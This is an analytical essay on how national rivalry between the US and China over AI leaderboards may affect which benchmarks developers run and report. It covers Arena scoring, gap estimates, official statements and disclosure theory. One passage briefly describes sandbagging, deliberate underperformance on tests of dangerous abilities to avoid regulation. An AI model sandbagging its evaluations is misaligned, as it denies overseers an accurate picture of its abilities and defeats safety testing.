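# How national competition over AI leaderboards affects what AI developers test and report

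## Benchmarks, model cards and the question of national rank

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek run their models on many benchmarks and publish results when they release a model. Customers and investors use the scores to choose between companies. Governments and newspapers increasingly treat them as a sign of how countries compare, above all the United States and China. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026), a commentary for an Indian think tank, describes a close tie between benchmark performance and perceptions of who leads the field, among governments as well as companies.

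National framing means presenting a model's score or rank as evidence of its country's standing. It gives developers an extra audience, which might change which tests they run and which results they report, or might affect only press coverage.

### From tasks to ranks

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, breaks a benchmark into parts. A test dataset holds inputs, each with its desired output. A metric is the rule for scoring the model's answers, usually as a single number. If a model answers 740 of 1,000 science questions correctly and the metric is the share of correct answers, the score is 74%.

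The tester decides how to word the prompt, whether the model may use tools, how long it may reason, and whether to count the first attempt or the best of several. Eriksson and colleagues note that small variations in prompts or formatting can change results significantly. A score therefore describes the model and the test settings together.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses a model's benchmark score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Bias arises when test questions leak into the training data or when a developer tunes the model to the test's format. Validity falls as models improve, because questions that every leading model answers correctly no longer distinguish between them. Some benchmark makers try to limit bias with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep private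 so that nobody can train on them.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation organisation, grades each model on a range of tasks and computes an overall score out of 100. The composite score from the firm Artificial Analysis combines 15 benchmarks, according to the catalogue described in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Whoever builds a composite must choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that combined rankings become more sensitive to seemingly minor changes as they include more tasks. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, is an alternative to simple averaging. It estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, so that models tested on different tasks can be placed on one scale.

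Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks by votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the names. A statistical model called Bradley-Terry then gives every AI model a score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the probability that A wins a vote against B is

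P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that best match the recorded votes. Only the difference a − b appears in the formula, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which matters when people express gaps in per cent. Arena rescales the scores like chess ratings, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

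Arena's scores are based on a sample of votes, so they have a margin of error. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each model's raw rank, which has no ties. The spread gives the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals of all the models allow. Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so a model can be first by raw rank but statistically tied with several others.

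### What developers publish, and who checks it

Most of the scores that reach the public first appear in a model card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its test results, uses and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), proposed the format as a one- to two-page record with nine sections: basic details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked for results by groups such as age, sex and skin type so that readers could see for whom a model fails. They expected users to compare models, but their nine sections don't include a table of rivals' scores. Developers of general-purpose models now often add one, and they also write longer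 versions of the card, which they call system cards.

The tests in these documents fall roughly into two kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as proving theorems or repairing software. A safety evaluation looks for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Some tests do both, such as a test of hacking skill. The distinction matters because a developer normally wants the highest capability score it can get, but may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to avoid regulation. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, which lets a company present a stronger model as a safer one.

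A self-reported result is a score that the model's own developer measured and published, while an independent result comes from someone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes documented cases of models doing worse in outside tests than their developers reported. Independence comes in degrees. Arena's voters don't work for the developers, but the company supports itself by offering evaluations to businesses and AI labs, according to its *FAQ*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its rulebook as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. It also lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and then decide what to release. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it receives enough new votes.

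Governments also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, has tested both American and Chinese models. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, tests Chinese models. All three are separate from the companies, but each is tied to a government with an interest in how its own country's industry looks.

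### From a company's score to a country's

Benchmarks test individual models. To rank countries, analysts group the models by their developers' nationality and compare the best model from each group. The national gap is the difference between two countries' best models, expressed in points, per cent or months.

Stanford HAI compared the best American and Chinese models using Arena scores from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a gap of 39 points or 2.7%. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of votes, ties aside. The percentage gap means very little because it comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, a score that depends on Arena's arbitrary zero point. If Arena had added 1,000 points to every score, the same votes would have produced a gap of 1.6%.

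The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time, using its own index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The average lag was seven months in data running to December 2025. Arena points instead measure how often users prefer one model to another today, so the gap can be small on one measure and large on the other.

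Esposito and Zhang's formula subtracts one country's best score from the other's, so if American and Chinese developers inflate their scores by the same amount, the biases cancel and the national gap is correct even though every score is wrong. Gaming shifts a national ranking only if one side does more of it or does it more effectively. Random noise does not cancel in this way, and because the formula uses the best model in each group, a country with many entries has more chances to get a high score by luck.

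The choice of test can matter more than any of this. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* examines SuperCLUE's October 2024 report, which covers models that are now long obsolete. Its results supported an American lead, a draw or a Chinese lead, depending on the category. An OpenAI model led in science and technical tasks with 86.07 points. In humanities tasks, the best foreign model scored 77.10 and the best Chinese model 76.96. Among small models with under 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the Chinese ones averaged 7.14 points more than the foreign ones.

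National rank also depends on how models are assigned to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns them by the location of the organisations their authors work for, and one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of these, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 points, above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152. Epoch treats the whole frontier since 2023 as American, but a British minister could cite the same listing to count Gemini 3 Pro as British too.

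A nationality label also doesn't show who uses a model. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone may download and run them, and an American firm can build a product on a Chinese model hosted on American servers. Epoch AI points out that the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI later estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because nationality and openness overlap so much, it is hard to separate a Chinese lag from an open-weight lag.

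A developer may start from another company's weights or train on text that another company's model generated, but a ranking by country does not show this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a new form on which developers would disclose these upstream models.

### Three choices and three explanations

If national framing affects developers at all, it must do so by influencing which tests they run, which results they publish and how they present them.

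Developers have a wide choice of tests. In June 2026 the *Evaluation Cards* catalogue held 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. Testing every model on every benchmark would produce about 3.7 million results, so the catalogue holds less than 3% of them, even if it contains no duplicates. Most of the gaps have harmless explanations (nobody needs to put a 2023 chatbot through a 2026 coding test), but a developer can always find some test that suits its model. Competing on a test can also be expensive. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for top scores on tests such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

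Selective reporting means publishing some tests, settings or comparison models and leaving out others because of how the results look. It is hard to detect because an outsider who finds no score for a test usually can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. Pre-commitment, or fixing the list of tests before seeing any results, would remove that doubt.

Presentation is the easiest thing for a developer to change. The developer chooses the rivals in the comparison table and the wording of the headline, and can call the same model the best open model, the best Chinese model or the best model at its price. It can also present finished results as a national achievement without running new tests, so patriotic language in a press release is weak evidence about testing.

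There are three explanations for how developers make these choices, and more than one may be true. One is that national rivalry leads developers to favour tests that make their country look strong and leave out embarrassing ones, because governments reward national champions or because nobody wants to give the rival country bad results to publicise. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the global "AI race" drives well-funded labs to outdo each other, and finds it plausible that economic and political motives lie behind the overselling of benchmark results. This is an argument about motives, and it groups economic and political ones together, though the difficulty is telling them apart.

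Ordinary commercial competition could produce the same behaviour without any national rivalry. Benchmarks are marketing material, as Eriksson and colleagues stress, and they attract customers and investors. Arena's scores from March 2026 lend some support to this explanation. The top four companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were all American and stood within 22 points of each other, a smaller gap than the one between the leader and the best Chinese model. An American developer that shades its results therefore has closer rivals at home than in China. If commerce is the cause, developers should be just as selective when competing with rivals from their own country.

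The remaining explanation is that national-security interest instead produces more and better testing. A government that fears a foreign model, or fears what its own companies' models could do in the wrong hands, has reason to pay for tests that no company would run. Esposito and Zhang give an economic argument for public funding. Whoever builds a good benchmark captures only part of its value to society, so private producers build too few. But their model also predicts that firms will try harder to influence benchmark design as the stakes attached to the scores rise. National prestige is presumably one such stake, so government interest could both improve the tests and increase the pressure to skew them.

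No study appears to have isolated the effect of national framing on what developers test or report. The closest is probably *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which models AI evaluation as a contest in which developers divide their investment among different capabilities. It finds that competition can bring developers' overall performance closer together while their systems keep distinct strengths. Because the contestants are developers rather than countries, the paper is relevant mainly to the commercial explanation.

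A direct test would be difficult to construct. National attention would have to vary while commercial pressure stayed constant, but the two have grown together since 2023. The test would also need the results that companies chose to withhold. The available evidence is indirect. Official statements can show that governments care about rank, but not that developers respond. Experiments and older national rankings, such as those of schooling or business regulation, can show whether people change their behaviour when their country is ranked, but in settings far from AI. Audits of published results are much closer to developers' actual choices and can show that reporting is selective, but not why. Government tests provide scores that the developer did not choose, and a state-run contest such as South Korea's makes national selection an explicit prize. Each kind of evidence partly fills a gap left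 by another, so an answer has to draw on all of them.

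## How officials and the press use rankings

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day it led Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. TNW reported that it also came third on Artificial Analysis's composite index, behind two American models. Axios covered the release in an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*. A week later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, cited a government test of the same model and wrote that the United States still led.

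Both statements were claims about countries based on evidence about one company's product. Readers can judge such claims better if they know what the available numbers measure.

### Estimates of the gap in 2026

In April, business press articles such as *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for the US lead over China, based on Arena votes in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put China's shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026).

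Government institutes measure the gap between AI models in months. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, Britain's AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Most recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

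| Published in 2026 | Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Stanford HAI | 39 points, or 2.7% | Users' votes on Arena in March, best American against best Chinese model |
| May 1 | CAISI | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks in five fields, combined by item response theory |
| July | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks, open models against closed ones |
| July 23 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | 6% in June | Benchmark scores, apparently from LiveBench |
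| October 9 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% | Apparently the same series, after a September release by DeepSeek |
| November 27 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | A possible future lag, not a measured one |

### Why the estimates disagree

In one article, China Daily gives the American lead as 2.7% in March, 9% in May and 3% in October. The two sets of percentages can't belong to one series, because the lead would have had to more than triple in two months and then shrink by two thirds.

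Stanford's percentage depends on Arena's arbitrary zero point, so only the 39-point gap is meaningful. A percentage of correct answers has a real zero, but the gap between two models still depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which leading models score close to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, or about 6% lower. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek scored 44%, which is about 44% lower. An analyst who averages many tests can get almost any figure between these two gaps, depending on how many of the tests have top scores close to 100%.

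User votes and task scores also measure different things. Arena's users only slightly preferred the answers of the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, to those of the Chinese model in Stanford's comparison. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and a different Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point difference means three times the odds of solving a given task. The comparison is rough because the Chinese models differ, but it suggests that two models can please users almost equally while one solves many more hard problems. The date of a comparison also matters. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, far above the best American model in Stanford's March snapshot.

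CAISI estimates a model's lag in months by finding an older American model of similar ability and counting back to its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model would have matched rivals only two months old. The estimate also depends on how fast American models were improving, because a large difference in ability can amount to only a few months when progress is quick.

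Such a lag measures how long catching up took in the past. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, matched a model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks, which put it four and seven months behind. AISI warned that these lags did not predict whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that two closed models had made in April.

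After Kimi K3 appeared, some commentators began measuring the gap between Chinese and American AI in weeks rather than months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The reasoning was that Kimi K3 beat every American model on Artificial Analysis's index except the two newest, which were only weeks old. But a new model usually ranks highest at launch, before competitors release newer ones. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the same index, behind newer models from four American companies, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), published by ABC News.

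An official or journalist can make the gap between countries' AI models look small by quoting user votes or a launch-week rank, or large by quoting results from hard private tests, without using a number that is simply wrong.

### How the press reports the gap

Estimates of how far China once trailed the US in AI vary as much as estimates of the current gap. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, wrote that China had gone from being up to five years behind to just a few months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalled expert estimates of three years or more in late 2022. In China Daily's article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the earlier gap at two to three years and the current one at two to three months. A longer original lead makes China's progress look more dramatic, and nobody measured that lead with the tests in use today.

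Reporters also drop qualifications when they draw conclusions about countries. The Axios article opens by saying that America's commanding lead is gone, and only further down says that the American cushion "may have collapsed". AISI compared open models with closed ones and cautioned against drawing inferences about abilities other than hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeated AISI's range under a heading about Chinese and American models. This is understandable, since both open models in AISI's published results are Chinese, but a closed Chinese model could not have affected the range.

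An October article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, was more cautious than Axios. It leads with the 3% figure and calls it the lowest on record, but it also says that the best American model was still ahead in March. It quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the Chinese testing institute CAICT, who considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Another Tsinghua professor says that China must still catch up in advanced chips and original research. One article doesn't represent the whole Chinese press, and admitting these weaknesses also helps the case for spending on Chinese chips.

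China Daily also switched to a measure on which a Chinese model came first, reporting that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary for Fortune in late November, Gul (2026) used another measure, the number of strong developers, and set three American champions against dozens in China. A country can trail on its best model but lead on usage or number of strong developers, so a writer who dislikes one ranking can usually find a more favorable one.

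### Official statements and the reports behind them

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan made comparing American AI with other countries' AI part of government policy (text reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In a chapter on free speech and American values, the plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a chapter on national security, it directs CAISI to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Under the plan, these security evaluations should also assess American and adversary capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition".

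The plan calls for a national comparison as one part of a security review, but it doesn't call for a league table or specify how to measure a lead. It also assumes that American models are ahead and gives this as a reason to test them, since their dangers are likely to show what adversaries will soon have.

CAISI published its first large comparison on September 30, 2025, with a NIST press release titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The release credits the Action Plan with directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It omits the plan's words "as appropriate" and the fact that the plan limits this instruction to censorship and party talking points.

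In the same release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models against four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best American model won on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and hacking, so "far behind" is a defensible description of DeepSeek's position in those two fields.

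However, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, found several disclaimers in the report that Lutnick's statement omits. CAISI called its findings preliminary and said that its measures had known methodological limitations. It also wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model", which is hard to reconcile with a claim of dominance. Lutnick also extended the findings from one Chinese company to foreign AI in general, which would include French and South Korean models that the report had not compared with anything. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* went further, dropping the "almost" and reporting that the American models won across 19 benchmarks.

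Lutnick's post on Kimi K3 in July 2026 was milder in tone but departed further from its source. He wrote that CAISI's latest report showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and praised American innovators for the country's continuing lead. The report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint British and American work that covered only hacking. The institutes used a small set of tests and took Kimi K3's overall score from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability.

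The post left out the most important word, "cyber". Lutnick was probably right that American models led overall, since Artificial Analysis also ranked two of them at the top. But neither a hacking test nor first place in front-end coding can establish whether they did.

The post also left out the report's less comfortable findings, that Kimi K3 had overtaken the previous best open model and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) kept the word "preliminary" but left out the report's main result, that Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models. He instead put Chinese models "potentially only 3-6 months" behind, and didn't mention CAISI's estimate of eight months from May. The two officials, from opposing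 parties, each chose the findings that suited a domestic argument. National rivalry can't fully explain their choices, because both were speaking for the United States.

### Gap figures in policy arguments

People on almost every side of the argument over what Washington should do used Kimi K3 to support their case. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, pointed to its first place in front-end coding as a warning against regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He blamed obstruction of data centres, state AI laws and a push for federal approval of models before release, according to TNW. A leaderboard can't show that any of these slowed American developers down. Federal approval was still a proposal, so it can't have held back the models that Kimi K3 beat.

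Khanna drew the opposite conclusion from a small gap, that the government needed to test Chinese models more thoroughly and tell the public more about them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick in July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. He said that recent Chinese progress exposed "alarming gaps", but affirmed that the United States led in the most advanced closed models (Cotton, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that lobbyists were urging the administration to treat open models as a security threat. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models.

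An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, recommends that the United States and its allies test new models together, partly because Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss such restrictions as protectionism. Joint testing could well produce better tests. It would also give Chinese developers a strong reason to care about the results, since they could lose a market if their models did badly.

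Supporters of export controls on chips can use almost any gap between American and Chinese models to argue for the controls. Ahmed, who warns of a nine-month lag, lists the controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, so a wide gap suggests that they work. When the gap looked narrow in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips and of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. His accusations, which may be true, make a narrow gap a reason for stricter enforcement rather than evidence that the controls have failed. In a statement that appears in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China's commerce ministry rejected the charge of distillation and responded to threats of sanctions.

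Reuters reported in early November 2026, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, that President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. He did not specify how to measure the gap or how large it would have to be. Every estimate in the table puts the United States ahead, so applying his condition requires a forecast of how guardrails would affect that position, which current rankings cannot provide.

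### Which uses changed a decision

No decision visibly depended on most of these statements. Lutnick's two statements announced existing results. Sacks, Khanna and Cotton used the gap to support requests. The sanctions that officials raised in July were threats, and the limits on open models were proposals.

The Action Plan's mandate changed what the government tested. CAISI ran its DeepSeek comparison in response to it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* later announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. It says the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives. These agreements are the most direct link in these documents between national policy and the tests that developers' models undergo. But they cover the government's tests,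 and don't show that a company changed its own tests or published different scores.

In June 2026, national-security interest was producing more testing, as one of the three explanations predicts, but less of it would be made public. An executive order of June 2 directed security agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of advanced models. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

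Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, used rivalry with China to argue for openness in a letter of June 30. The letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and asked the administration to let it publish where possible. CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment three weeks later, but whether the letter had any effect is unknown. If the administration allows reports on Chinese models that perform worse than American ones while holding back reports on American models, it is itself reporting selectively, but one published assessment is too little to establish such a pattern.

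CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models had also narrowed. The 2025 DeepSeek report covered censorship and security as well as performance. The May 2026 report covered costs and still included the capability comparison that supplies the headline number. The Kimi K3 assessment dealt with hacking. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, the only subject on which the Action Plan expressly asks it to publish.

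The timing of the Kimi K3 test may be the best sign that a model's prominence can affect testing. In its July analysis, AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot released the weights, which the company had promised for July 27. But the joint assessment came out on July 23. Because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, the two institutes could run only some of their hacking tests. Neither cited the leaderboards as a reason for testing early, and a capable model that anyone would soon be able to download was reason enough to hurry. But testing early, though it made the assessment less thorough, gave Lutnick a result to cite within a week of the model's release.

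## What theory predicts about reporting under national rivalry

Officials and journalists can argue over a model's rank without affecting what any developer does. Economists and sociologists have studied how people respond when others start judging them by a number, and their theories suggest what developers might do if national rank mattered to them. Much of this work is about banks, schools and ordinary products, so it offers hypotheses about AI developers rather than evidence.

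### When a score becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968 and found that the demand for money had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years this relationship broke down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, but stayed stable for a narrower measure. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries, almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In 1975 Goodhart joked that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

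A benchmark score is useful because more capable models usually score higher. But if a developer trains a model for the benchmark, its score can rise without its ability improving. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before September 5, 2021, but none added later. The model had probably memorised the older problems, which can happen by accident or by design.

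Goodhart's explanation of the British case is a reason for caution about blaming governments. In 1971 the authorities moved away from direct limits on bank lending, and banks began to compete for market share by paying more interest on large deposits. Some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back in a bank. Broad money, the central bank's chosen measure, grew much faster than incomes could explain, and commercial competition caused much of that growth. Government interest in AI rankings could likewise coincide with distorted scores without causing them.

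In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a retrospective on a central-banking blog, Goodhart added that authorities with a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation. A minister who has just praised a domestic company's rank has a similar reason not to investigate it, while the company's commercial rivals and foreign governments have an incentive to do so.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society bases decisions on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a school experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to test questions. Campbell also trusted Chicago's census figures more than its election results, because votes had long decided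 who got jobs and power, while politicians had hardly used the census.

By this reasoning, treating leaderboards as a contest between countries should have done little harm to AI reporting so far, because few government decisions have visibly depended on a country's rank, whereas scores have helped companies win customers and investors for years. National pressure should be strongest where a government awards money or contracts based on the result.

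The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They use the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Schools moved money towards what the ranking counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Deans who thought the ranking was a poor measure adapted to it anyway, because applicants and employers relied on it. An AI developer with no patriotic feeling could respond to national rank in the same way if someone with power over its funding or permits cared about that rank.

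These accounts predict a direction but not a size, and Goodhart calls the law a throwaway line that rested on limited observation. Esposito and Zhang offer something more exact for a single benchmark question. Its power to tell models apart is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which developers have trained on the question or tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability. A question of ideal difficulty with z = 0.4 keeps 60% of its power. But z rises in the same way whether developers want to please customers or ministers, so a worn-out benchmark is no evidence for either motive.

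### Why silence should count against a developer

A developer can leave out a bad score instead of inflating it, but the classic theory of disclosure predicts that leaving it out won't work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) make this argument for sellers who know more about their product than buyers do. In both papers, a seller can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever it discloses.

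Suppose ten developers have scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Buyers know these scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that everyone has the average score, 55. The five developers with scores of 60 or more then gain by publishing. Buyers realise that the remaining scores are between 10 and 50, and lower their guess to 30. The developers with 40 and 50 then publish, which lowers the guess to 20. The developer with 30 publishes next, followed by the one with 20. Only the developer with 10 has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

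In practice, AI developers often don't report whether their training data overlaps with test questions. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study that found such reports for only 9 of 30 models. If silence counted as bad news, every developer with clean training data would have wanted to report that it was clean.

In the 1980s the accounting scholars Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye analysed two reasons why firms may continue to withhold information. Verrecchia's reason was the cost of disclosure. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing a score costs the equivalent of k points. If every developer scoring below x stays silent, buyers assume that a silent developer scored x/2. A developer scoring exactly x is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when x − k = x/2, so x = 2k. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers scoring below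 20 therefore stay silent. For AI developers the costs include computing power and staff time, and a detailed report on a hacking test could also help attackers.

Dye's reason is that buyers may not know whether the seller has any information to disclose. Let p be the probability that a developer ran the test, and suppose that a developer that didn't run it can't prove this. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score at all, and buyers have to average over both. With x now a fraction of the top score, developers hide everything below the x that solves

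px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0.

If half of developers run the test, those that did can hide scores below 41 out of 100. The cut-off falls to 24 if 90% run it, and to zero if buyers know that everyone does. This is the theoretical case for pre-commitment or a compulsory test, because under either one developers could no longer claim that they had nothing to report.

An inattentive audience has a similar effect. If half the readers assume an average score of 50 whenever a number is missing, and the developer cares about the average opinion of all readers, it hides scores below 33. Framing results as a national contest probably attracts more inattentive readers. An engineer who wants a coding assistant may notice that a coding test is missing, but someone who reads that one country has overtaken another doesn't know which tests to look for.

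Withholding a test result helps a developer less when the model's weights are open, because outsiders can download the model and run the test themselves. A Chinese developer of an open model can delay a bad capability score but can't suppress it for long. The delay may still help the developer, since most press coverage of a model appears in the week of its launch.

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good news. A high score for hacking skill may impress a defence ministry and alarm a regulator, so whether the developer reports it depends on which of them it expects to read the document.

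Adding outside testers doesn't necessarily leave the public better informed. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study several informed parties who report to the same audience. When disclosure costs money, under some conditions each party reveals less if it expects others to reveal more, and better outside information can leave the audience worse off. When concealing or falsifying results carries a penalty instead, each party reveals more if it expects others to do so. A government test could therefore lead a developer to publish less of its own testing, unless concealment is penalized.

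### How choosing benchmarks creates a lead

Selective reporting can produce a convincing lead from accurate scores. Suppose models A and B are equal overall, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. A's developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the 8 on which A does best against B.

Those 8 are the top 40% of the results. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the top 40% averages about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, so A appears to lead by 0.97 × 3 = 2.9 points. (With 20 benchmarks, the expected figure is slightly lower, 2.8.) A would trail by an average of 1.9 points on the other 12 benchmarks. The size of the false lead depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran, which outsiders usually don't know.

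| Benchmarks run | Apparent lead on the best 8 | Average difference on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none left out |
| 10 | 1.0 points | −3.8 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | −1.9 points |
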